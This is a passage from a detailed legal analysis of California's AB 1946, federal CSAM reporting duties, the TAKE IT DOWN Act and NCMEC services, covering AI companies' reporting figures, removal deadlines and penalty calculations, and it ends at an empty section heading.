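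NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough for the police to act on, which usually means details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It calls the report "informational" if the company sent too little, or if the image is a viral one that many people have already reported. NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. (These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, so the two counts must overlap or cover slightly different periods.)

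Analysts also label the files by type of content and the apparent age of the child. At least three reviews must confirm that a file is CSAM before NCMEC adds its hash to the list it shares with companies. At the end of 2025, that list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. A federal report can therefore affect what happens later under AB 1946, because a picture that one company reports in March may be a "known hash match" on another platform by summer.

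NCMEC can ask a company to take down an image, but section 2258A gives it no power to order removal or to fine anyone for a poor report. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025. Companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove an image or video, half a day longer than AB 1946 will normally allow.

### The one place where AB 1946 relies on the federal duty

Section 3273.67 of the Civil Code caps the statutory damages a depicted individual can recover from a platform. For most violations, the cap falls from $250,000 to $75,000 each if the platform meets five conditions. Three concern NCMEC's Take It Down service and one concerns prompt replies to users. The fifth is that the platform "reports identified child sexual abuse material" to the CyberTipline, "as required by Section 2258A".

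Under this clause, the duty to file CyberTipline reports remains federal, so California's public prosecutors cannot seek a penalty under AB 1946 for a platform's failure to file one. The only consequence is that the platform loses its chance of the lower cap if someone sues it for mishandling a report. The 2023 law contained the same condition.

The clause does not make clear which images a platform must report to qualify for the lower cap. AB 1946 defines "child sexual abuse material" broadly enough to include nude pictures that fall outside the federal reporting duty. Read alone, the first half of the clause would require a platform to report those pictures too. The second half implies that it need not, because federal law cannot "require" a report that it does not cover. The second reading is better, because under the first the reference to section 2258A would have no effect.

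It is also unclear how good a platform's reporting record must be. The clause could require that the platform generally files its reports, that it filed one for the image in the lawsuit, or that it has never missed one. Under the last reading, no large network could qualify for the lower cap. Because federal law lets a provider include almost no details in a report, a platform could probably meet the condition with reports that are useless to the police.

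### From a user's report to a CyberTipline report

In one of the two reports of 4 January 2027, the woman in Sacramento reports a photograph of real abuse whose hash is already on the lists. Her message alone may not give the platform actual knowledge, because nobody at the company has checked her accusation. Once software matches the photograph to a picture that NCMEC's analysts have confirmed, the platform would struggle to deny actual knowledge. It must then block the photograph within 48 hours under state law and report it "as soon as reasonably possible" under federal law.

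AB 1946 gives companies actual knowledge more often. Section 2258A does not require a company to open the complaints it receives, so a company that ignores them can argue that it never knew what was in them. AB 1946 requires a person to review a reported image that matches no known hash, unless the platform has already blocked it. If the reviewer sees a child in sexually explicit conduct, the company has actual knowledge.

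If the platform tells the user in writing that it has determined the image to be CSAM, that message is dated evidence of what the platform knew. If the image also meets the federal definition of child pornography, the platform would have difficulty explaining why it had not filed a CyberTipline report.

In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), the federal appeals court for California let a boy pursue a claim that Twitter, now X, had negligently failed to report videos of him to NCMEC promptly after it knew about them. A trafficker had obtained the videos from him when he was 13. According to his lawsuit, when he reported them to Twitter, the company replied that it had reviewed them and found no violation, and it took them down only after a federal agent intervened. Under AB 1946, Twitter would also have owed him a decision within a week, but wrongly deciding that the videos were not CSAM would still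 have met that deadline.

Neither law requires the platform to tell the user whether it has contacted NCMEC. A user who wants to be sure NCMEC receives a report can file one directly through the CyberTipline. Members of the public filed about 170,000 reports in 2025, including more than 5,700 from victims.

### Images that a platform must block but need not report

If the San Jose picture, the fake nude of a 14-year-old, shows only nudity, it is CSAM under AB 1946 but not child pornography under federal law. The platform must block it, but section 2258A does not require a report.

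The federal list of reportable crimes confirms this, because every image crime on it must involve child pornography, and a fake nude is not in itself trafficking or enticement. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to post such a picture of a minor with certain motives, such as humiliating or harassing them, but Congress did not add that crime to the list.

| Material | Must the platform block it under AB 1946? | Must it report it under section 2258A? |
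|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child in sexually explicit conduct | Yes | Yes |
| Convincing fake of a real child in sexually explicit conduct | Yes | Yes |
| Photorealistic image of an invented child in sexually explicit conduct | Yes | Yes |
| Convincing fake that shows a real child nude, with no such conduct | Yes | No |
| Teenager's own nude photograph, with no such conduct | Yes | No |
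| Obscene drawing of an invented child | Yes | No |
| Messages, without images, in which an adult presses a child for sex | No | Yes |

AB 1946 covers obscene drawings through section 1466A, the federal obscenity statute. An older federal law, which OpenJurist's *42 USC 13032* reproduces, required companies to report violations of section 1466A. The current list of crimes they must report omits that section, so a platform that finds only an obscene cartoon has no federal duty to report it.

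Platforms will have more trouble distinguishing nudity from sexually explicit conduct than dealing with drawings, because reviewers can disagree about whether a pose is lascivious. Many platforms will probably report the San Jose picture anyway because the federal fines are large. If the classmate who made the fake threatens to publish it unless the girl sends real nude pictures, the threat may be enticement, which the platform must report once it knows about it.

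A platform can usually choose to report a nude fake that it is not required to report, at least if someone posted it in public. But the Stored Communications Act restricts what a company may disclose about private messages. The act's exception for reports to NCMEC under section 2258A might not cover a picture that falls outside that section, though the recipient's consent would normally allow the disclosure.

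On its *Generative AI (GAI)* page, NCMEC urges people to report nude or exploitative AI images of children, including those made with "nudify" apps. So the girl in San Jose or her parents can report the fake image to the CyberTipline even though the platform is not required to.

### Are AI companies providers?

The definition of a provider predates generative AI, and no court appears to have decided whether offering a chatbot or an image generator makes a company a provider. The best argument that it does is based on the words "computer storage or processing". A person who uploads a photograph to an AI editor and asks for changes is using the company's computers to process a file. If the service saves the conversation, it also stores the file. A company whose AI app has group chats or a public feed is even easier to classify as a provider, because the app's users communicate with each other.

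A company could reply that its users communicate only with the company. In *In re JetBlue Airways* (2005), a federal trial court in New York held that an airline did not become an electronic communication service or a remote computing service by running a booking website. By analogy, the company could argue that when its chatbot answers a typed question, it is selling its own product and not processing the customer's data. That argument has some force for a text-only chatbot but is much weaker for a tool that accepts and alters customers' pictures.

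The companies that have addressed the question publicly have accepted the duty. In a letter of 22 April to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, xAI described itself as "committed to our obligations under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A" (Fernández, 2026). Amazon (2026) used similar words in its own letter of the same day, though it would be a provider anyway because it sells cloud storage. NCMEC also treats AI firms as ordinary reporters, and its 2025 report includes Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, and the image-generation company Invoke AI. These positions do not bind a court, but a company would find it awkward to deny a duty it has accepted in writing.

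A company that qualifies as a provider because of its cloud service or chatbot probably also has to report CSAM it finds in its training data. Developers collect billions of images from the web, and no customer has uploaded or sent them. The older law covered anyone who learned of a crime "while engaged in providing" a service to the public, which might have excused a developer that found the image while preparing data. Section 2258A now applies simply to "a provider" that has actual knowledge. A laboratory that trains models but offers the public no service probably does not have to report.

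The reporting system does not reach people who download an AI model and run it at home unless they share the results through a provider's service, as Steven Anderegg did on Instagram.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which AI companies have registered with NCMEC or filed reports. More than 2,000 companies have registered, but just over 300 filed any reports in 2025. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC which companies had filed the reports linked to generative AI and which had neither registered nor reported. A company that filed no reports did not necessarily break the law, since it may have found nothing or never looked.

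### What AI companies report

| Company | Period | CyberTipline reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to June 2025 | 75,027 |
| xAI | 2025 | More than 135,000 |
| xAI | 1 January to 22 April 2026 | More than 127,000 |
| Amazon, from scans of AI training data | 2025 | 1,098,047, of which it later confirmed 4,376 |
| Invoke AI | 2025 | 2,838 |

The OpenAI figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of press coverage. It was about 80 times the figure for the same months of 2024, according to MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material*. OpenAI reports requests as well as uploads, so the total can include requests for abuse images that ChatGPT refused, even though no image exists.

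xAI filed almost as many reports in the first 16 weeks of 2026 as in all of 2025, which is about three times the daily rate. The period includes the weeks when users were making sexualised pictures with Grok. But Fernández's letter also describes new investment in detection, and it does not separate reports about uploaded images from reports about images that Grok made. The figures alone cannot show how much of the increase was extra misuse.

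MediaPost also names Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that have reported material to NCMEC. When a company has large services outside AI, readers can learn little about its AI products from its overall total. Meta filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, and most of them presumably had nothing to do with image generators. According to Briefly, Google publishes its totals without the share linked to AI.

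### How useful the reports were to the police

The largest set of AI reports came from Amazon AI Services, a separate account that Amazon created for suspected CSAM it found while scanning public web data for training. NCMEC told the U.S. Senate committee in March 2026 that police could act on none of the account's 1.1 million reports because they contained no information about a location or a suspect. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon's explanation that the data came from third parties and that it had warned NCMEC about the problem when it set up the channel in 2024.

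That defence is only partly convincing. Amazon could not have known who first posted a picture online, but a web address would at least have let NCMEC ask the hosting company to remove it. Amazon later supplied addresses for confirmed images where it had them, so the information was available in some cases.

After people reviewed the matches, Amazon concluded that 99.60% were false positives. It withdrew 1,093,671 reports and left 4,376 in place. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes an earlier statement to Bloomberg, in which an Amazon spokesperson said the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" so as not to miss anything.

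A scanner can be accurate on most pictures and still produce a result like this. Amazon scanned billions of items. If it scanned at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,800. But real CSAM was so rare in the data that false matches outnumbered correct ones by 250 to one.

The episode matters for AB 1946 because a "known hash match" lets a platform skip the human review. Users' reports should contain a far higher share of real CSAM than a random sweep of the web, so a platform's matches should be much more reliable than Amazon's. But AB 1946 does not set a threshold for what counts as a match, and a platform with a loose threshold could take down many lawful pictures without anyone reviewing them.

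xAI's reports had a different weakness. More than 90% were at first of no use to investigators because they contained so little about the users. Fernández wrote that xAI "promptly" arranged a meeting when NCMEC complained, and by 10 January 2026 had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller details. NCMEC's account is less flattering. It met xAI's staff at their headquarters and then had to take the matter to X Corp., the company behind the social network, before the reports improved.

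Reports from companies outside the AI industry also had weaknesses. Just 4% of reports from the dating app Grindr contained any location. Police found more than 80% of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback unusable. Meta (2026) objected to NCMEC's description of Meta's programme and called the description disappointing. Section 2258A lets providers decide which details to include, so weak reports did not necessarily break the law.

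Political pressure seems to have led companies to improve their reports in ways the statute does not require. Grassley wrote to eight companies in April 2026, and by August NCMEC had reported that all eight had made substantial improvements, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people check its matches before it files a report, and xAI includes the user's prompt, if there was one. The committee's summary does not give the share of reports that the police can now use, and nothing in the law stops the companies from reversing these improvements.

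### Why 1.5 million reports did not mean 1.5 million AI images

NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in 2023, when it counted 4,700. It counted 67,000 for 2024 and initially 1.5 million for 2025. By August 2026, it had replaced the 2025 figure with "more than 400,000", which excludes Amazon's training-data reports.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | NCMEC's count in March 2026 | NCMEC's later count |
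|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | Left out |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 | More than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 | More than 145,000 |
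| Other uses, such as sexual chats | More than 3,000 | More than 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | More than 133,000 | More than 200,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | More than 400,000 |

The original total misled many people. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (September 2025) announced that AI-related reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. News stories described this as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. A letter to NCMEC on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that about 380,000 of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and that none of those involved AI-generated material. They were supposed matches to known images already on the web. The letter treated the matches as correct, but Amazon's review later showed that nearly all were wrong.

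California's Senate Judiciary Committee also used the old figure of 1.5 million in its June 2026 analysis of AB 1946, two months after Amazon had told Grassley about the false positives. The correction weakens the argument that demand for training data could make the reasoning of *Osborne* apply to synthetic pictures. The remaining 4,376 confirmed files from Amazon and some 12,000 reports from other companies are still alarming, but they are a small fraction of the committee's figure.

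The revised total of 400,000 reports does not measure images either. Only about 7,000 of them, less than 2%, are in the category for users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC has also used a figure of 182,000 for people "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it, but that figure includes the 145,000 reports about files without a text prompt. Some of the users in those reports may have uploaded an existing abuse picture to a chatbot without asking it to make anything. NCMEC cannot tell what the AI did in about half of the 400,000 reports.

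The increase from 67,000 to 400,000 probably reflects some real growth in misuse, along with more users, more scanning and new companies filing reports. Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026), a story on research by the child-safety institute Childlight, led with the rise since 2023 but included the researchers' warning that changes in detection and reporting may have contributed.

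NCMEC's labels on individual files come closer to a count of images. Its staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies flagged about 11,000 in the same period, although the reporting form has had a box for flagging AI-generated material since October 2023. NCMEC takes the gap as a sign that companies label poorly. It could also be partly because companies cannot tell which files are AI-generated, a difficulty that would matter to reviewers under AB 1946 who have two days to judge a realistic picture. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children who were targeted with such images, often by people with direct access to them.

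*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it taken down, identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures count images rather than reports. They are much smaller than NCMEC's because they cover only what one hotline found, and they too can rise when analysts search harder.

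## The federal Take It Down Act and the same images

The girl in the San Jose picture can also request its removal under the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The Act protects adults and minors whose intimate images appear on a platform without their consent.

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) combines a criminal law with duties for platforms. The criminal law took effect immediately, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains. Anyone who posts an intimate image of an identifiable minor, real or forged, to humiliate the minor or arouse someone faces up to three years in prison. Threatening to post a forged one carries up to 30 months. On 9 April 2026, an Ohio man who had used AI became the first person convicted under the Act, according to the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

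The Act's new crimes do not cover child pornography, which other federal laws already punish. The Act's duties for platforms, which began on 19 May 2026, do not exclude it, so victims can use the removal process for those images too.

### Which platforms must remove images

A website, app or online service that serves the public is a "covered platform" if it primarily provides a forum for user-created content, such as messages, videos or games, or if it publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. Congress excluded email, broadband providers, and most sites whose operators choose the content themselves and offer comments or chat only as an extra.

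The federal definition is broader than California's in several ways. It does not require profiles or lists of connections, so it can cover the anonymous image boards that AB 1946 misses. It also covers nonprofits and has no exclusion for end-to-end encryption. But the running app whose members follow each other might fall under AB 1946 alone, because its social features could be a "substantial" function without being what the app primarily provides.

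The removal process is harder to apply to private messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the platform duties, includes messaging services in its guidance for businesses. However, the process applies to images "published on the covered platform", and a company could argue that a picture sent to one person is not published. If the chat is encrypted, the company may also be unable to find the picture.

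### What a valid request contains

Only the person in the image, or an "authorized person" acting for them, can make a request. It must be in writing and include:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details
- contact information

Congress did not define "authorized person." A 14-year-old's obvious choice is a parent, but the text does not expressly prevent her from authorizing a friend.

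A person does not need an account to request removal under the Take It Down Act, and the FTC advises platforms to consider how people without one can easily send a request. AB 1946 covers reports only from a "user", which may exclude people without accounts. This difference could matter more if platforms respond to AB 1709 by keeping under-16s off, because children without accounts can still appear in other people's posts.

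The Act has no special rule on consent by minors. If a 15-year-old posts a nude picture of herself and someone she has authorised later asks the platform to remove it, the platform could argue that she consented to its publication. She could answer that someone pressured her into posting it, because consent under the Act must be voluntary and free from coercion. Under AB 1946, her consent makes no difference.

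The Act covers AI-made images if they are convincing enough to be digital forgeries. It takes its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from section 6851, which AB 1946 also references, and defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. Congress evidently thought that the wording of section 6851 could include fakes. This further weakens the argument that AB 1946's reference to that section limits the state law to authentic pictures.

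### The 48-hour limit and identical copies

The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to "identify and remove any known identical copies".

The FTC reads the duty broadly and tells platforms to find the copies and remove them within the same 48 hours. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick, also applies the deadline to duplicates. The word "known" could limit the duty to copies a platform is already aware of, but that would leave the platform nothing to "identify". The word "identical" is a firmer limit. A cropped version of the San Jose picture is not identical, so the girl might have to send another request for it.

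The Act protects platforms from claims over images they remove in good faith when the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. AB 1946 has no matching clause. Neither law gives the uploader a right to appeal.

### What the FTC has done since May 2026

The Act treats a failure to "reasonably comply" with the removal duties as a violation of an FTC rule, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores them and gives state prosecutors no role in enforcing these duties.

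In the week before the duties began, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Apple, Discord, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X. The template for these letters, the FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, sets out how the agency interprets the Act. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or have no process for making them. The site's address begins with "TakeItDown", so it is easy to confuse with NCMEC's service. Victims still have to send the removal request to the platform itself.

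The next day, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. In the template for those letters (FTC, 2026), the agency said its staff had found potential violations, including the lack of a removal process, and asked each company to make contact within 48 hours. The agency also said the letter was not a formal finding.

These letters went to operators of a kind of AI tool that AB 1946 usually does not cover, but their legal theory is unclear. FTC staff quoted both tests for a covered platform without choosing between them. A tool that shows a fake nude only to the person who requested it is not obviously a forum and may not have "published" anything. The FTC would have a stronger case against a site with a public gallery.

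The FTC told businesses in *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that it was monitoring compliance and investigating violations. In a consumer alert of 23 September, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), it asked people to report platforms that had not acted within 48 hours. All of these steps are warnings or advice, not lawsuits or fines.

### NCMEC's Take It Down service

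NCMEC's service shares the Act's name but does not depend on the law. NCMEC's *Take It Down* describes a free, anonymous tool for people who have nude, partially nude or sexually explicit images of themselves from before they turned 18. The tool hashes an image stored on the person's device, and participating platforms scan their public or unencrypted services for a match.

The service can help before anyone has posted the image, for example when someone is threatening a teenager with it. A single submission also reaches every participating platform, whereas a request under the Act or a report under AB 1946 goes to one company.

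Platform participation is voluntary, and the hash identifies only exact copies. NCMEC warns that platforms may have limited ability to remove older posts. California's Assembly privacy committee noted that Meta funds the tool. AB 1946 gives platforms a reason to join, because participation is one of the conditions for lower damages.

The girl in San Jose may not be able to use NCMEC's service. If she has seen the fake only on a friend's phone, she has no file to hash, and NCMEC tells people not to download an image in order to submit it. The platform could submit a hash itself after it removes the picture. The FTC encourages platforms to share hashes of minors' images with NCMEC's service and hashes of adults' images with StopNCII, a similar service.

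### How the Act compares with AB 1946

The California Senate Judiciary Committee described AB 1946 as aligning the state's definitions and timeline with the Act. The final versions still differ considerably.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | AB 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them | Any user who lives in California |
| Images covered | Intimate images of identifiable people of any age, including digital forgeries, published without consent | CSAM, including some images of invented children |
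| Deadline for removal | 48 hours from a valid request, with no express extension | 48 hours from a report, or up to 10 days if events beyond the platform's control cause delay |
| Answer owed to the complainant | None, though the FTC says platforms should explain the outcome | Written confirmation within 72 hours and a final decision within 7 days |
| Private messages | No express exclusion, but the image must be "published" | Covered on social media platforms unless end-to-end encrypted |
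| Who can sue the platform | The FTC | The Attorney General, local public lawyers and the depicted individual |

### One picture, two people reporting it

Suppose the girl in the San Jose picture reports it herself at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027, using a form that collects everything both laws require. Under either law, the platform has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to take the picture down. The FTC would also expect the platform to remove identical copies by then. Only AB 1946 entitles her to written replies.

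If the platform ignores her, she can complain to the FTC and to California's public lawyers. She can also sue the platform under AB 1946. If she forgot to sign the form, the platform could argue that the federal deadline never started, but the state deadline would still apply.

Suppose the girl does not know about the picture and her classmate reports it instead. The classmate's report is not a valid federal request, so the platform has no duty under the Take It Down Act. AB 1946 sets the same deadlines as before, and the classmate receives both replies. The platform does not have to tell the girl anything, even if it decides the picture is CSAM. She can still sue if the platform mishandles the report, but she may first have to learn about it from her classmate. If she then authorises the classmate to act for her, the classmate can also send a federal request.

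The result also depends on where the picture appears and where the classmate lives. If the picture is on an anonymous image board, AB 1946 would not apply, and only a request from the girl or someone she authorised would count. If it is on a social network but the classmate lives in Nevada, AB 1946 gives the classmate no right to report it, even though the girl lives in California.

### Complying with one law but not the other

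The federal process cannot start until the victim, or someone acting for them, knows about the image, so AB 1946's most useful addition is the right of other people to report it. The right to sue also matters, because a victim who relies on the federal Act depends on the FTC to take up the case.

A platform could comply with the Act but breach AB 1946 if it:

- accepts reports only from the person in the image
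- removes the picture but never replies to the person who reported it
- deletes identical copies but makes no effort to find cropped ones
- leaves up a 15-year-old's nude picture because she posted it herself

It could comply with AB 1946 but breach the Act if it:

- blocks the reported picture on time but takes a week to remove identical copies
- turns away a victim who has no account or lives outside California
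- provides a prominent reporting button but no plain-language explanation of its federal duties

An outage could also lead to different results under the two laws, because the Act has no equivalent of AB 1946's 10-day extension. The platform would have to argue that it had "reasonably" complied with the federal deadline despite the delay.

A platform can comply with both laws despite these differences. Leaving aside whether federal law preempts any of the state's rules, it could accept both kinds of complaint through one form. The form would need to make the federal statement about consent optional, because a classmate reporting the San Jose picture may not know whether the girl consented.

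## Penalties, damages and liability for exploitation

Public lawyers and the person in the image can sue a platform that mishandles a report under AB 1946. A user who only reported the image cannot sue for damages under the law. A separate part of the act, section 3345.1 of the Civil Code, makes platforms liable for much larger sums if they knowingly facilitate the commercial sexual exploitation of minors.

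| Claim | Who can sue | Amount | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties for mishandling reports | The Attorney General, district attorneys, city attorneys and county counsels | Up to $250,000 a day, with a limit of $75,000 for some first failures to reply properly | The Survivor Support Fund, if the Attorney General wins |
| Damages for mishandling reports | The depicted individual | Actual losses, plus up to $250,000, $125,000 or $75,000 per violation | The depicted individual |
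| Damages for knowingly facilitating commercial sexual exploitation | The victim | $1 million to $4 million for each act | The victim |

### Civil penalties

According to the chaptered text on GovBuddy, a company can owe up to $250,000 for each day that it:

- has no reporting tool that meets the law's standards
- fails to have a person review an unmatched image that is still up
- does not contact the user by the method the user chose
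- fails to block a qualifying image within 48 hours
- fails to give notice of a delay, or misses the 10-day limit that then applies

The company may also have to pay the reasonable fees of the public lawyers for these violations. The law sets no separate penalty for failing to repair a broken tool, but a company whose tool is broken is already failing to provide one. In June 2026, auditors from the Children's Advocacy Institute looked for Facebook's federal removal process on its desktop site and found that several links to reporting resources led to blank pages. If the state reporting tool fails like that in 2027, Facebook's owner, Meta, could owe up to $250,000 for each day.

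These figures are maximums. The law sets no minimum and lists no factors for a court to weigh when setting a civil penalty. It is also unclear whether the daily limit applies to the company as a whole or to each report. If a network leaves 40 reported images up for one day too long, the maximum could be $250,000 under the first reading or $10 million under the second.

Government lawyers do not have to sue. The Assembly Appropriations Committee noted in May that the state Department of Justice would avoid enforcement costs if it brought no cases. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 1946 (Wicks and Krell)* (2026) favoured public enforcement because government lawyers have the resources to take on wealthy companies. It suggested leaving out district attorneys because most of their offices have no civil enforcement unit, but the Legislature kept them in.

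### Penalties for late replies

A company that misses the 72-hour deadline for confirmation or the seven-day deadline for a final answer can owe up to $75,000 for a first violation. The limit rises to $250,000 a day for later violations, or once a violation has lasted five calendar days. "First" could mean the company's first violation ever or its first for a particular report. If it means the first ever, a large network would soon face the higher limit.

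A platform that never replies may not benefit from the lower limit. The duty to contact the user in writing is separate from the reply deadlines, and breaching it carries the $250,000 daily limit from the start. A public lawyer could argue that never replying breaches that duty, and that the lower limit therefore applies only to late or incomplete replies.

The penalties for late replies have an exception for reports by a depicted individual, or by a user on that person's behalf. The exception removes these reports from both the $75,000 and the $250,000 limits, and no other clause sets a penalty for them. The Legislature probably meant only to deny companies the lower limit when they ignore a victim. If the girl in San Jose reports the picture and gets her final answer a week late, the company may owe no civil penalty for the delay, though it would owe one if her classmate had made the same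 report without acting on the girl's behalf.

A company that fails to block the girl's picture faces both penalties and damages, so it is hard to see why a late reply to her should be treated differently. Perhaps the Legislature thought she did not need the protection of penalties for late replies because she can sue for damages herself. Public lawyers could still seek a court order to make the company answer her.

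### Outages, court orders and the Survivor Support Fund

A company owes no civil penalty for any period in which circumstances beyond its reasonable control caused the violation. It must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than is usual in civil cases. It must also show that the violation was not due to its own acts or omissions, including a failure to maintain adequate systems.

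The April version of the bill required outside circumstances to be "solely" responsible for an outage. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary asked whether an outage would still count as solely outside the platform's control if a flood destroyed its servers and an engineer then switched off the reporting tool. Wicks removed "solely", but that may not help the company much in such a case, because the engineer's decision is still an act by the company.

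The defence does not apply to a depicted individual's claim for damages. Against such a claim, the company would have to rely on the 10-day extension for delays.

Public lawyers can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply immediately. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that an appeal could weaken this remedy, because it normally suspends an order that requires a company to act unless the Legislature provides otherwise. AB 1946 contains no such provision. Penalties keep accruing until the company complies, though, so a long appeal could be expensive.

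Penalties that the Attorney General collects, minus legal fees and costs, go to the Survivor Support Fund. According to the official digest on CalMatters, the fund pays for grants to community organisations that directly serve vulnerable people in areas with a high concentration of sex trafficking. The California Victim Compensation Board awards the grants, but only after the Legislature appropriates the money. The girl in San Jose has no right to any of this money. AB 1946 does not specify where penalties go if a local public lawyer wins the case.

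### Damages for the person in the image

A depicted individual can recover actual losses, such as the cost of therapy, as well as statutory damages and legal fees, even if someone else reported the image. A parent, guardian or other authorised representative can sue for her, but the damages belong to her.

In the April version, a depicted individual who had not made the report could sue only if the platform failed to block the image. The final text lets her sue over any violation of section 3273.66. This may give her a broader claim than a depicted individual who did report, because only the clause for those who report excludes suits over a defective reporting tool. A court might apply the exclusion to both, since both claims lead to the same remedies.

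Nobody can claim damages over an image of a child who does not exist, because a "depicted individual" must be a real person. If a platform ignores a report of such an image, only government lawyers can act.

Statutory damages have three possible caps:

- **$250,000 per violation** is the normal limit.
- **$125,000 per violation** applies if the platform permanently blocked the reported image before the lawsuit began.
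- **$75,000 per violation** applies to failures to block or reply properly if the platform meets five conditions.

Within these limits, a court must consider how wilful and severe the violation was and whether the platform has broken the law before.

The drafting of the $125,000 cap leaves unclear whether it covers a platform that blocks an image late. The cap applies to a platform that blocked the image "pursuant to subdivision (d)", which has included the 48-hour deadline since the August amendments. A claimant could argue that a platform that blocks an image on day nine has not acted pursuant to that subdivision. The platform has the better argument, because the cap's main purpose seems to be to give platforms that missed the deadline a reason to act before a lawsuit.

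If a platform has not completed the steps from contacting the user to giving a final answer within 60 days of a report, the law presumes that it is liable for statutory damages. For a report made on 4 January 2027, the presumption applies after 5 March. The platform can rebut it, for example by showing that the image was not CSAM. A claimant can sue earlier but has to prove the violation without the presumption. The 60 days matched the longest extension under the 2023 law, but AB 1946 has cut that extension to 10 days.

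AB 1946 also preserves claims for deceit, meaning a false statement by someone who does not believe it. If a platform tells a user that it has blocked an image when it knows the image is still up, the user may have a claim even if she is not in the image. She would have to show that she relied on the lie and suffered harm.

### Conditions for the $75,000 cap

To qualify for the lowest cap, a platform must:

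1. register with NCMEC's Take It Down service and take part in it
2. receive updated hashes of identified CSAM from the service at least every 36 hours
3. remove the CSAM that those hashes identify within 36 hours of receiving them
4. report identified CSAM to the CyberTipline as federal law requires
5. confirm to a reporting user within 36 hours that it has received the report, and send a final written determination within 30 days

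The fifth condition does not match AB 1946's new deadlines. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3273.67* shows the same two limits in the 2023 law, so the Legislature evidently left them unchanged when it rewrote the rest.

| | New legal deadline | Deadline for the lowest cap |
|---|---|---|
| First written reply | 72 hours, with the actions taken | 36 hours, to confirm receipt |
| Final written determination | 7 days | 30 days |

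A platform that sends its first reply after 50 hours complies with the law, but it cannot use the lowest cap if it later misses another deadline. It can still use that cap if it sends its final answer after 20 days, even though this breaks the law. Platforms are safest if they acknowledge every report within 36 hours and follow the new deadlines for everything else.

The $75,000 cap does not apply when a platform fails to have a person review an unmatched image. The limit for that failure is still $250,000, or $125,000 if the platform blocked the image before the lawsuit.

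### The cost of leaving an image up for 10 days

Suppose the classmate reports the San Jose picture at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027, on her own account. The platform sends a full confirmation that afternoon, and a reviewer recommends blocking the picture. The recommendation then sits in a queue until 9 a.m. on Thursday 14 January, when the platform blocks the picture and sends its final answer.

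The picture stayed up for 10 days after the report. The platform had 48 hours to block it, so the block came eight days late. The final answer was due on 11 January and is three days late. The table shows the maximum for a platform that has never missed a reply deadline before, if a court counts each missed deadline as one violation when it awards damages.

| | Platform meets the five conditions | Platform does not |
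|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty for blocking eight days late | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Civil penalty for the late final answer | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Statutory damages for the two violations, if the girl sues after the block | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,225,000** | **$2,325,000** |

If the girl sues on 13 January, while the picture is still up, the second platform loses the $125,000 cap. Its statutory damages could then reach $500,000 and its total $2,575,000. The first platform's total would stay the same. Either platform could also have to pay for the girl's actual losses and legal fees.

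Meeting the five conditions therefore saves the platform at most $350,000 in this case. It does not reduce civil penalties, which make up most of the total. But those penalties depend on a public lawyer suing over a single picture, and a court could award far less than the maximum. If no public lawyer sues, meeting the conditions could still cut the platform's maximum statutory damages from $500,000 to $150,000.

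(A court that counted calendar dates instead of full days would find nine days of late blocking, from 6 to 14 January, and the first penalty could reach $2.25 million.)

### Commercial sexual exploitation

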